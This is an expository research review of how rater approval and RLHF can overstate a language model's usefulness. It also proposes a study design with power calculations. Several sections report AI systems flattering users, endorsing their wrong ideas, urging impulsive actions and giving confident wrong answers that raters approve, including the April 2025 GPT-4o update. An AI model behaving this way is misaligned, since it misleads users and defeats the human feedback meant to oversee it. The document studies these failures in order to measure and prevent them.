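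Raters can miss errors even when nobody has trained a model to hide them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave outputs an overall score and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so an inaccurate output can still score well overall.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the shares of outputs with a factual error according to each group, leaving out refusals:

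| Wording | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but evidently they often didn't, or didn't look hard enough. The cautious answers may have had a lower error rate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

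The researchers were not neutral judges. They also checked only 300 outputs across five styles, or about 60 per style if split evenly. At that size, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs and could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups of judges is much too large to be due to chance.

If raters prefer assertive answers, RLHF would reward models for producing them. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's models at the same quality score. The researchers call this comparison preliminary because the models differ in base model and training data. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

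In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open base models to imitate ChatGPT's answers and found an even wider gap between rater approval and accuracy. They used SFT, not RLHF, so the study shows what raters can miss but doesn't show how RLHF affects a model.

In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations did not raise scores on any of the benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Exact-match scoring, which penalises conversational answers, may explain some of that drop.

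The imitation models closely copied ChatGPT's style. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to about 98%, the same as for ChatGPT. One answer about reinforcement learning algorithms had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so replacing people with a language model would not have exposed the problem.

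Imitation did improve accuracy when the training data matched the test. The same base model scored 27 after training on 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions, with answers from ChatGPT. Raters' approval of the broadly trained model did not show that it lacked this knowledge.

### Better tools and AI help

Raters make mistakes even when they can research an answer online, though they might make fewer with more time and help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested 475 people on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The raters could research each sentence online before judging its accuracy, and individually they were right 75.1% of the time.

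Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy to 80.6%. Each sentence had between five and six ratings on average. If raters this accurate made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time, so many raters must have been wrong about the same sentences.

An AI fact-checker with search access was 87.7% accurate, but human raters did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (71.3% against 60.5%). Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing the raters the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When the raters saw the AI's verdict and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

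The study did not compare models before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether such help would have prevented the extra false approvals that Wen and colleagues found. It suggests that how well raters evaluate answers depends on what they see as well as how much time they have.

Developers may also fail to notice when their raters' judgments are poor. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of the choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't prove that they were arbitrary, since people may forget a close decision.

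In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the strength of the reward signal, but the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. With half the labels corrupted, choosing the answer with the highest reward was no better than choosing at random, even though the reward scores kept rising.

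### When approval is good evidence

Rater approval is good evidence of a response's quality when raters can check what matters in the time they have. OpenAI's labellers could do this when they looked for invented facts in InstructGPT's summaries. Approval is also good evidence of the quality of a story or a birthday message, where there may be no hidden error.

Rater approval is weaker evidence of correctness for a long technical answer, a program with unusual edge cases or advice whose results come later. Raters judge these partly by signs of quality, such as confidence and consistency. Those signs may be useful for judging a model trained without RLHF, because careless answers often look careless. RLHF can make them less useful by teaching a model to produce them whether or not the answer is right.

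The false positive rates from the reading task show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all answers are correct and raters approve 80% of the correct ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being correct. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 55%, only slightly above the 50% chance before rating, while the overall approval rate rises from about 60% to 73%.

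## What users accomplish and what deployed assistants have shown

Finished tasks are the most direct measure of usefulness because finishing a task includes reading the answer, checking it and fixing any mistakes.

Suppose a task takes T minutes without help, and asking a model and checking its answer takes a minutes. If the answer is usable with probability p, and the user otherwise does the task alone, the expected time is

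$$a + (1-p)T$$

The model saves time only if p, the chance that its answer is usable, is greater than a/T, where a is the time spent asking and checking and T is the time the task takes without the model. On a 10-minute task with 3 minutes of asking and checking, a base model whose answers are usable 35% of the time saves 30 seconds on average. A tuned model at 50% saves 2 minutes. But if its answers take a minute and a half longer to read, the saving falls to 30 seconds, even if raters prefer the longer answers. This holds only if users notice bad answers. When they don't, they finish sooner with a wrong result, so a study has to check the result as well as measure the time.

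Researchers seldom test base models this way. People differ widely in speed and skill, so a study needs many participants. Researchers also have to decide how to prompt the base model, since most users have never worked with one. Base models can also be hard to obtain. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, note that the service they used to run two base models no longer offers them.

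### Five tasks with base and tuned models

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers do five tasks with a model's help. They called their method HALIE and chose tasks that resembled common requests in the InstructGPT study. Two of the four models were base models, OpenAI's Davinci (a version of GPT-3) and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. The other two, TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, were instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. Comparing Davinci with TextDavinci shows the effect of instruction tuning as a whole but can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

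For four of the tasks, the results and the users' ratings of the model's helpfulness (out of 5) were:

| Task | Result measured | Davinci (base) | TextDavinci (tuned) | Helpfulness, base | Helpfulness, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | Correct answers | 48% | 69% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Crossword | Correct letters | 55% | 63% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Editing summaries | Words changed (fewer is better) | 14.2 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
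| Writing metaphors | Quality, judged by other people | 88% | 78% | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The quiz provides the best evidence that tuning helped people complete a task. The 342 participants answered half the questions with a model and half without. Their accuracy on the assisted questions was 21 percentage points higher with TextDavinci than with Davinci. They also took less time (1.4 minutes per question versus 2.1) and sent fewer queries (1.8 versus 2.7). The other three differences in results could be due to chance.

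Much of the quiz gain probably came from easier access to what the model already knew. Lee and colleagues sent the users' words to the model unchanged, so Davinci users had to work out how to prompt a base model. One found that "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer. For the summaries and metaphors, the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. The tuned model's lead in helpfulness was more than a point on the two tasks without examples and at most 0.4 points on the two with them. The tasks differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if examples gave the base model some of the benefit of tuning.

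On the crosswords, users' ratings of a model did not always match how well they did with it. The 350 participants each spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles, and they rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five. But it led to significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle, and on another, people did worse with either tuned model. TextBabbage users got the fewest letters right overall (47%), yet they rated it more fluent than Davinci and at least as helpful.

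Lee and colleagues suspect that the tuned models' fluent, confident mistakes seemed helpful. For example, when a participant asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage's answer was "The United States". A crossword at least gives people a chance to catch such mistakes, because a wrong word often won't fit the crossing letters.

Ratings from people who hadn't done the task could mislead in a different way. Outside raters found TextBabbage's summaries the most faithful to their source, judging 89% of them consistent, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But the people who edited the summaries changed more words in TextBabbage's than in any other model's. TextBabbage copied long stretches of the original, which probably kept its summaries accurate but left more editing to do.

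The base model did better on the metaphor task. Writers accepted 71% of Davinci's suggestions and 51% of TextDavinci's, and they spent less time on each sentence with Davinci (36 seconds against 44). With only 32 writers, the difference in time may be due to chance. The difference in acceptance was statistically significant, and it is consistent with the loss of variety that other researchers have measured after tuning. In samples from the fifth task, a conversation, all five of TextDavinci's replies to "I have a cat" asked for the cat's name. Davinci gave five different replies, but one of them, "This sentence is false," was irrelevant.

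### Programmers' speed and preferences

Mozannar and colleagues measured how fast 243 people, most of them computer science students, could program with different models. Each participant had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as possible. A control group worked without a model. The others had either autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or a chat window. The models came from four families, and the table covers the three that the team tested in both forms:

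| Model family | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| Code Llama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

The control group took 400 seconds per task on average. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. The team tested GPT-4o only as a chatbot, and it saved 60 seconds. However, the GPT-4o group took part later, so it wasn't randomly assigned alongside the others.

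Users worked faster with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but their speed didn't rise in proportion to the scores. Code Llama 34B's chat version scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B's, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. A large benchmark gain after tuning may therefore bring a much smaller gain for users.

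User preferences predicted time savings less well than benchmarks did. People worked faster with Code Llama 34B than with 7B, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other two models'. The share of accepted suggestions that people kept in their code matched the time savings better than the acceptance rate did, and was higher for Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 than for 7B.

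The study also comes close to comparing base and tuned models. The two Code Llama base models provided autocomplete, and their instruction-tuned versions provided chat. Across model families, participants rated chat significantly more helpful than autocomplete but performed similarly with both. The study can't show what tuning contributed, because the interface changed too, and some people may simply prefer asking questions to having suggestions appear while they type.

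Chat users also complained that large blocks of text took time to read, and one wanted the assistant to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only".

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and the programming tasks were short. Current assistants can do much more of a task on their own, so the gap between base and tuned models has probably changed in size.

### Users who don't notice poor help

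A more recent experiment shows how little users' own reports can reveal about the help they got. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates fix faulty machine learning programs with two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed one to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users' ideas even when they were wrong. Each student used each chatbot on a different program.

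Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's accuracy score with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet their ratings of the two for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. Only seven students described a difference related to sycophancy. One who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions.

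A standard benchmark would also have missed the difference. The sycophantic chatbot scored 82% on multiple-choice questions in college computer science, and the ordinary one scored 80%. The difference appeared when students brought their own misconceptions to the chatbot and acted on its replies.

Self-reports had some value, since students did sense that their programs had improved more with the ordinary chatbot. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in the helpfulness ratings. The set-up also made the contrast unusually strong, because a separate model identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot, and the researchers encouraged students to state their own theories instead of asking openly what was wrong. Still, results differed tenfold while ratings of the chatbot barely differed, which is a good reason not to use such ratings as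 a substitute for results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which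 had limited sycophancy.

This early assessment by OpenAI did not come from a controlled experiment. The update also included more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before release, the update generally did well in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No test required for release measured it either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it launched the update.

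The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of information. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, so its results could also improve because users liked being agreed with.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and over the next two days it restored the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a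 launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Why people approve of flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people who ask for personal advice. They first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. The models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

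The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The estimated effects of endorsement, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
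|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thus gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to apologize or make amends. Of those who had received an endorsement, 50% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the rest. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". A friendlier tone didn't change the effect on their judgments, so correcting for style probably wouldn't remove it.

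It is harder to establish whether the advice served them badly. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due. For the real ones, the researchers had only the participant's side, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The study also measured people's intentions, not whether their relationships got better or worse. It had no neutral condition, so the effects show the difference between being endorsed and being criticized. Part of the gap in rated quality may come from people marking down a reply that told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues looked into neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

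### Choosing the version that voters like

Developers can also optimize for approval by choosing among finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than another. Suppose 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena's regression for length and formatting can't remove this error, because it comes from chance in the voting, not from style. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead will be real, but measuring how much requires new votes on the chosen version.

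Access to Arena's data gives developers a second advantage. The paper estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In the paper's experiments, training on even limited extra Arena data improved scores on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 20% to about 42%. The paper interprets such gains as overfitting to Arena rather than better general quality. Some of the gain could still be useful to people who ask the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. Tests on unrelated tasks would help show whether general quality improved too.

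In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, said it planned to make improvements as a result of its discussions with the researchers, but it disputed some of their facts. It put open models' share of the leaderboard at 40.9%, not 8.8%, citing statistics it had published in April 2025. That correction matters to the argument about which developers benefit most from the site, but not to whether picking the best of 27 private scores exaggerates a model's strength.

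### Two different comparisons

None of these cases of optimizing for approval includes a base model. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o with an earlier version, also post-trained with reinforcement learning, whose responses it considered more balanced. The incident is therefore evidence about the choice of reward. The withdrawn version may still have been far more useful than its base model for most tasks.

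The user experiments also don't show how much sycophancy RLHF adds. Bo and colleagues instructed models to be sycophantic, and Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took opposite sides. Neither team changed how a model was trained or measured how often a prompted base model flatters people. Their results do show that people can prefer the reply that serves them worse, so training on their preferences could teach a model to give such replies.

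A tuned model's lead in votes, thumbs-up or return visits may therefore exaggerate its usefulness. The 21-point gain on the HALIE quiz doesn't have this problem, because Lee and colleagues counted correct answers. But that gain came from instruction tuning, and the quiz doesn't show whether adding RLHF would have raised the score further.

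## A study design that splits the gain into its parts

None of the studies described so far measured correctness, blind preference and users' results at every training stage of the same model. A team with the checkpoints could do so in five steps: set up the versions to compare, sample the tasks, measure the results, repeat the preference votes with style held constant, and sample many answers to each question.

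### Four arms and a budget for prompts

The study compares four setups: the bare base model, the prompted base model, the SFT model and the model after RLHF. All four answer the same requests, so the differences between consecutive setups show what the prompt, SFT and RLHF each added.

The team first has to decide which checkpoint counts as the base. Ettinger and colleagues report that midtraining raised Olmo 3 7B's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. A study that starts after midtraining does not measure that gain, so a checkpoint from before midtraining would be a useful fifth arm.

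The prompted base model needs a well-chosen prompt, because a weak one would make tuning look better than it is. The team could test up to 20 candidates, including published prompts such as URIAL, on 200 practice requests and keep the one that scores best. It should not reuse those requests, because with only 200 of them, the best of 20 equally good prompts can look 6 or 7 points better than it is by luck.

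The SFT and RLHF models should get their own chat templates and recommended sampling settings, since a mismatched format can ruin a score.

Teams without their own checkpoints can use open models. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model, the SFT model and a later checkpoint in seven families, including Olmo 3 and InternLM2. It calculated the differences within each family before averaging them, so that differences between families wouldn't be mistaken for effects of training. The later checkpoint came from DPO in some families and from reinforcement learning in others, so the average over all seven doesn't estimate the effect of RLHF alone.

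### Tasks from real use

The study should use real requests, collected with permission from people who had no part in the training, because who writes the prompts can change the result a great deal. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a comparison in which raters preferred one team's tuned model to its base by 64% to 2% on the team's own prompts, but only by 21% to 9% on other people's. Another team's SFT model did better on other people's prompts than on that team's own.

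The team should report results for each type of task separately, then weight them by how common each type is to get an overall figure. The tasks should include some that need variety, such as suggesting names for a shop. For these, the team should collect perhaps 16 answers from each arm and count how many are usable and different from one another.

Some tasks should also run over many turns, because some differences between base and post-trained models don't appear in single decisions. In the *Coopshift* experiments, copies of a model played 200 rounds of games in which each player gains by letting the others cooperate. When the models' context included the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for the base models, 8 for the SFT models and 11 for the later checkpoints.

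### Correctness, preference and the user's result

Researchers can determine correctness with an answer key, program tests, or experts who have enough time to check. For each arm, they should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong, in case the grader failed to parse correct ones.

For the preference votes, raters see two answers in random order and don't know which arm produced each one. They need to be able to pick a winner, "tie" or "both fail". In the comparison on other people's prompts, 34% of the votes were ties and 36% were "both fail", so forcing raters to pick a winner would have hidden how often both answers failed.

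For a subset of tasks, the team randomly assigns people to arms, has them do the tasks with the model's help, and records their scores and times. It should also record whether the model's own answer was right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects could cancel out in an average over both cases.

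People's confidence in a model is a poor substitute for measuring the results they get with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people explanations at three lengths and with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident that the model was right, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

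### Rewriting the answers

Regression can adjust votes only for the style features it includes. If the team rewrites the answers, it can set the style itself.

The study starts with one answer from the prompted base model and one from the RLHF model. A language model rewrites each answer twice, once in plain paragraphs and once with the headings, lists and friendly tone of an assistant. Raters' votes should reflect content when they compare the two answers in the same style, and style when they compare the two versions of one answer. The rewriter should remove filler but keep every claim, so some difference in length will remain if one answer contains more claims.

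All four texts should be rewrites, even if an original already had the right style, because rewriting can change more than the intended feature. In *RATE*, a method for finding out what reward models respond to, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change one feature of a film review, and it also corrected the typos. They then added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, and measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's score. Comparing originals with rewrites suggested that it did, because the rewrites had fewer typos. The false effect disappeared when they had GPT-4o change each rewrite back and compared the two rewritten versions.

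This works only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so most of the money for this step would go to raters.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs made this way on people, with 100 pairs for each of five features, including length, lists and flattery, and three votes per pair. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Across all five features, the models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A rewriting study that relied on LLM judges could therefore be badly wrong about how style affects people's choices.

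Their printed example shows how hard it is to change an answer's length without changing its content. The short answer says that regular exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The long one also advises jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty, but its design is otherwise a good model for this step. It tests reward models on right and wrong answers written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown), in every combination. The top-ranked reward model chose the right answer 74.7% of the time when the styles matched, 89.0% when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and 46.6% when the wrong answer did. But the concise answers to chat questions averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so the concise versions must have left things out.

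The team therefore has to check its rewrites. It can grade them for correctness again, since rewriting should not change any arm's accuracy. Hua and colleagues warn that a language model can introduce hallucinations when it edits content, and this check would catch many of them. Separate raters can judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. In *AuthorMix* (2026), a study of style transfer, three raters per text chose between "fully preserved", "partially preserved" and "substantially changed".

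A simple classifier can test whether the styles match by predicting which arm an answer came from, using only features such as length and formatting. With two arms and well-matched styles, it should be right about half the time. In a similar check on the data for *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no style-only classifier exceeded 65% accuracy.

### Many answers to each question

To separate gains in ability from gains in access, the team samples perhaps 256 answers to each question from the prompted base model and calculates pass@k. Any question that the RLHF model answers correctly but the base model never does is a candidate for an ability gain.

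It is only a candidate, because the base model might succeed on the next attempt. After n failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is 1.2% for 256 attempts. The questions also need answers that are hard to guess, since the model could easily guess right by chance in 256 attempts.

Sampling more answers per question also makes the accuracy scores more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. In that case, averaging four answers per question instead of using one halves the variance of the score. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

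### A worked example

Suppose the team tests the four arms on 1,000 questions with definite answers and gets these (invented) results:

| Arm | Accuracy | Gain over the arm above |
|---|---|---|
| Bare base | 42% | |
| Prompted base | 55% | +13 points |
| SFT | 58% | +3 points |
| RLHF | 62% | +4 points |

Comparing only the bare base model with the finished model would show a gain of 20 points. A prompt accounts for 13 of those points, and RLHF added only 4 to this particular SFT model. RLHF might have added more or less if the team had applied it directly to the base model.

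The RLHF model solves 620 of the questions. Suppose the prompted base model, given 256 attempts at each, solves 605 of those at least once. The other 15 may reflect a gain in ability, so at most about 1.5 points of the final accuracy look like new ability. If the SFT model solves 12 of those 15 when given 256 attempts at each, most of that apparent gain came from SFT.

Raters also compare the RLHF model's answers with those of the prompted base model. They prefer the RLHF model's answers 78% of the time, and 60% of the time after the team matches the styles. The log-odds fall from ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 to ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so by this measure about 68% of the preference was presentation gain.

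Correctness alone would explain only part of the rest. Suppose a rater always picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise chose at random. With accuracies of 62% and 55%, that rater would prefer the RLHF model 53.5% of the time. Any preference beyond that could come from more complete or relevant answers, or from differences in style that the rewriting did not remove.

### How many questions and votes

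Each arm answers the same questions, so only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them. Suppose the SFT and RLHF models disagree in this way on 20% of questions, with the RLHF model right on 12% and the SFT model on 8%. The team wants 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level. Miller's formula for paired questions then gives

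$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.20 - 0.04^2}{0.04^2} \approx 970$$

If the team treated the two scores as independent rather than paired, it would need about 2,350 questions per arm. The 3-point gain from SFT is harder to detect. Even with paired scores, it takes more than 1,700 questions at the same rate of disagreement, so a study with 1,000 could easily miss it.

Telling a 60% preference from 50% takes about 194 independent comparisons. That is enough to show that some preference remains after rewriting, but not to measure how much of the original preference came from style. With that many comparisons, the 95% interval around 60% runs from 53% to 67%, so the share of the original log-odds due to style could be anywhere from 44% to 90%, even if the original 78% were exact.

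User studies can detect only large effects at a reasonable cost. Detecting a gap like the one on the HALIE quiz (48% against 69%) takes about 83 independent answers per arm, while detecting a smaller gap (55% against 60%) takes about 1,530.

### Clusters and multiple tests

Votes are seldom independent. Five people who judge the same pair are reacting to the same two answers, and a rater who likes lists brings that taste to every vote. If each prompt gets m votes and each rater casts k, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of about

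$$1 + (m-1)\rho_{\text{prompt}} + (k-1)\rho_{\text{rater}}$$

where the two ρ terms are the correlations between votes that share a prompt or a rater. With five votes per prompt, 20 per rater and correlations of 0.3 and 0.05, the factor is 3.15. The 194 votes become about 610, on 122 prompts and from 31 raters. With only one vote per prompt the total would be about 380, so it's usually better to add prompts than to collect more votes on each one.

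Benchmarks have clusters too. The 9,622 questions in DROP share 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times as large as under the usual calculation.

Four arms make six pairs, so comparing every pair on five types of task takes 30 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 79%. The team should therefore name its main comparisons in advance. If these are the three steps between neighbouring arms, a simple correction divides the 5% threshold by three, which raises the number of questions needed from 970 to about 1,300.

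To get a separate result for each type of task, the study needs that many questions of each type. With 200 questions of one type, even a test uncorrected for multiple comparisons would reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, covers paired, clustered and multiple comparisons.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that an LLM judge adds an error that more questions can't remove, because the same judge grades every answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that switching judges could change the leniency of the grading by up to 56 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that in two applications the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. A team that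 uses LLM judges should use several and include the differences between them in its margins of error.

### How the design can fail

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The prompt search ended too soon | The best practice score was still rising when the budget ran out |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Hand checks find more of them in one arm than in another |
| The rewriter changes content | An arm's accuracy differs before and after rewriting |
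| The rewritten styles still differ | The classifier can tell which arm wrote an answer |
| Raters can't judge correctness | When only one of two answers is right, they pick it about half the time |
| The analysis underestimates chance | Two sets of answers from the same model differ "significantly" in more than 5% of tests |
| The study isn't sensitive enough | It misses a difference that the team created on purpose |
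| The base model saw the questions in training | Its score drops when the team changes the numbers in them |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two of these checks, a comparison of a model with itself and a test on known differences. It also sets in advance the largest difference that will count as none. Without such a limit, a small study that finds no significant effect of RLHF could be mistaken for proof that RLHF has no effect. The team might, for example, agree to conclude that RLHF left accuracy unchanged only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies within 2 points of zero.

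Repeated runs also show how much a score varies when the model hasn't changed. Olmo 3's developers ran benchmarks three times on 14 models. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports standard deviations of 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU.

None of these checks can show whether spending the same money on more SFT would have brought the same gain as RLHF. To test that, the team would have to spend the RLHF budget on training another SFT model and include it in the comparison. Laubrock used this kind of control on a small scale, with fine-tuning data that differed only by 2,000 added examples, each correctly labelling a news text as written by a person or by AI. With these examples, the model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but ranked chat messages in the wrong order. Even a controlled comparison can therefore produce opposite results on different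 tasks.

### A cheaper version

Most outsiders have only a base model and the released assistant. They can still compare three arms: the base model alone, the base model with a prompt, and the assistant. In the worked example, they would find that the prompt added 13 points and post-training added another 7, but they couldn't tell how much of the 7 came from SFT and how much from RLHF.

Choosing pairs that already have similar lengths can replace the rewriting. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) did this before asking people to compare fact-checking articles. The AI's articles averaged 335 words, so the study used only human-written ones of 250 to 400 words, which left 167 pairs. This method takes almost no work, but it leaves formatting and tone unmatched. It also drops the requests on which the two models' answers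 differ most in length, and tuning may have changed those answers the most.

An LLM judge can do most of the grading if people check a sample of its verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, under some conditions, a judge corrected this way gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone, because it can grade many more answers. Even a corrected judge may favour answers in its own style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced judges' preference for their own answers but did not eliminate it.

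The correction is the earlier formula for approval, solved for c, the share of answers that are really correct. T and F are now the rates at which the judge passes correct and wrong answers:

$$c = \frac{\text{pass rate} - F}{T - F}$$

If the judge passes 85% of correct answers (T) and 25% of wrong ones (F), a pass rate of 61% means that 60% of the model's answers are correct. The human sample has to cover each arm separately, because tuning can make wrong answers more convincing and so raise F. If F were 40% for the assistant's answers, the same pass rate would mean that only 47% of them were correct.
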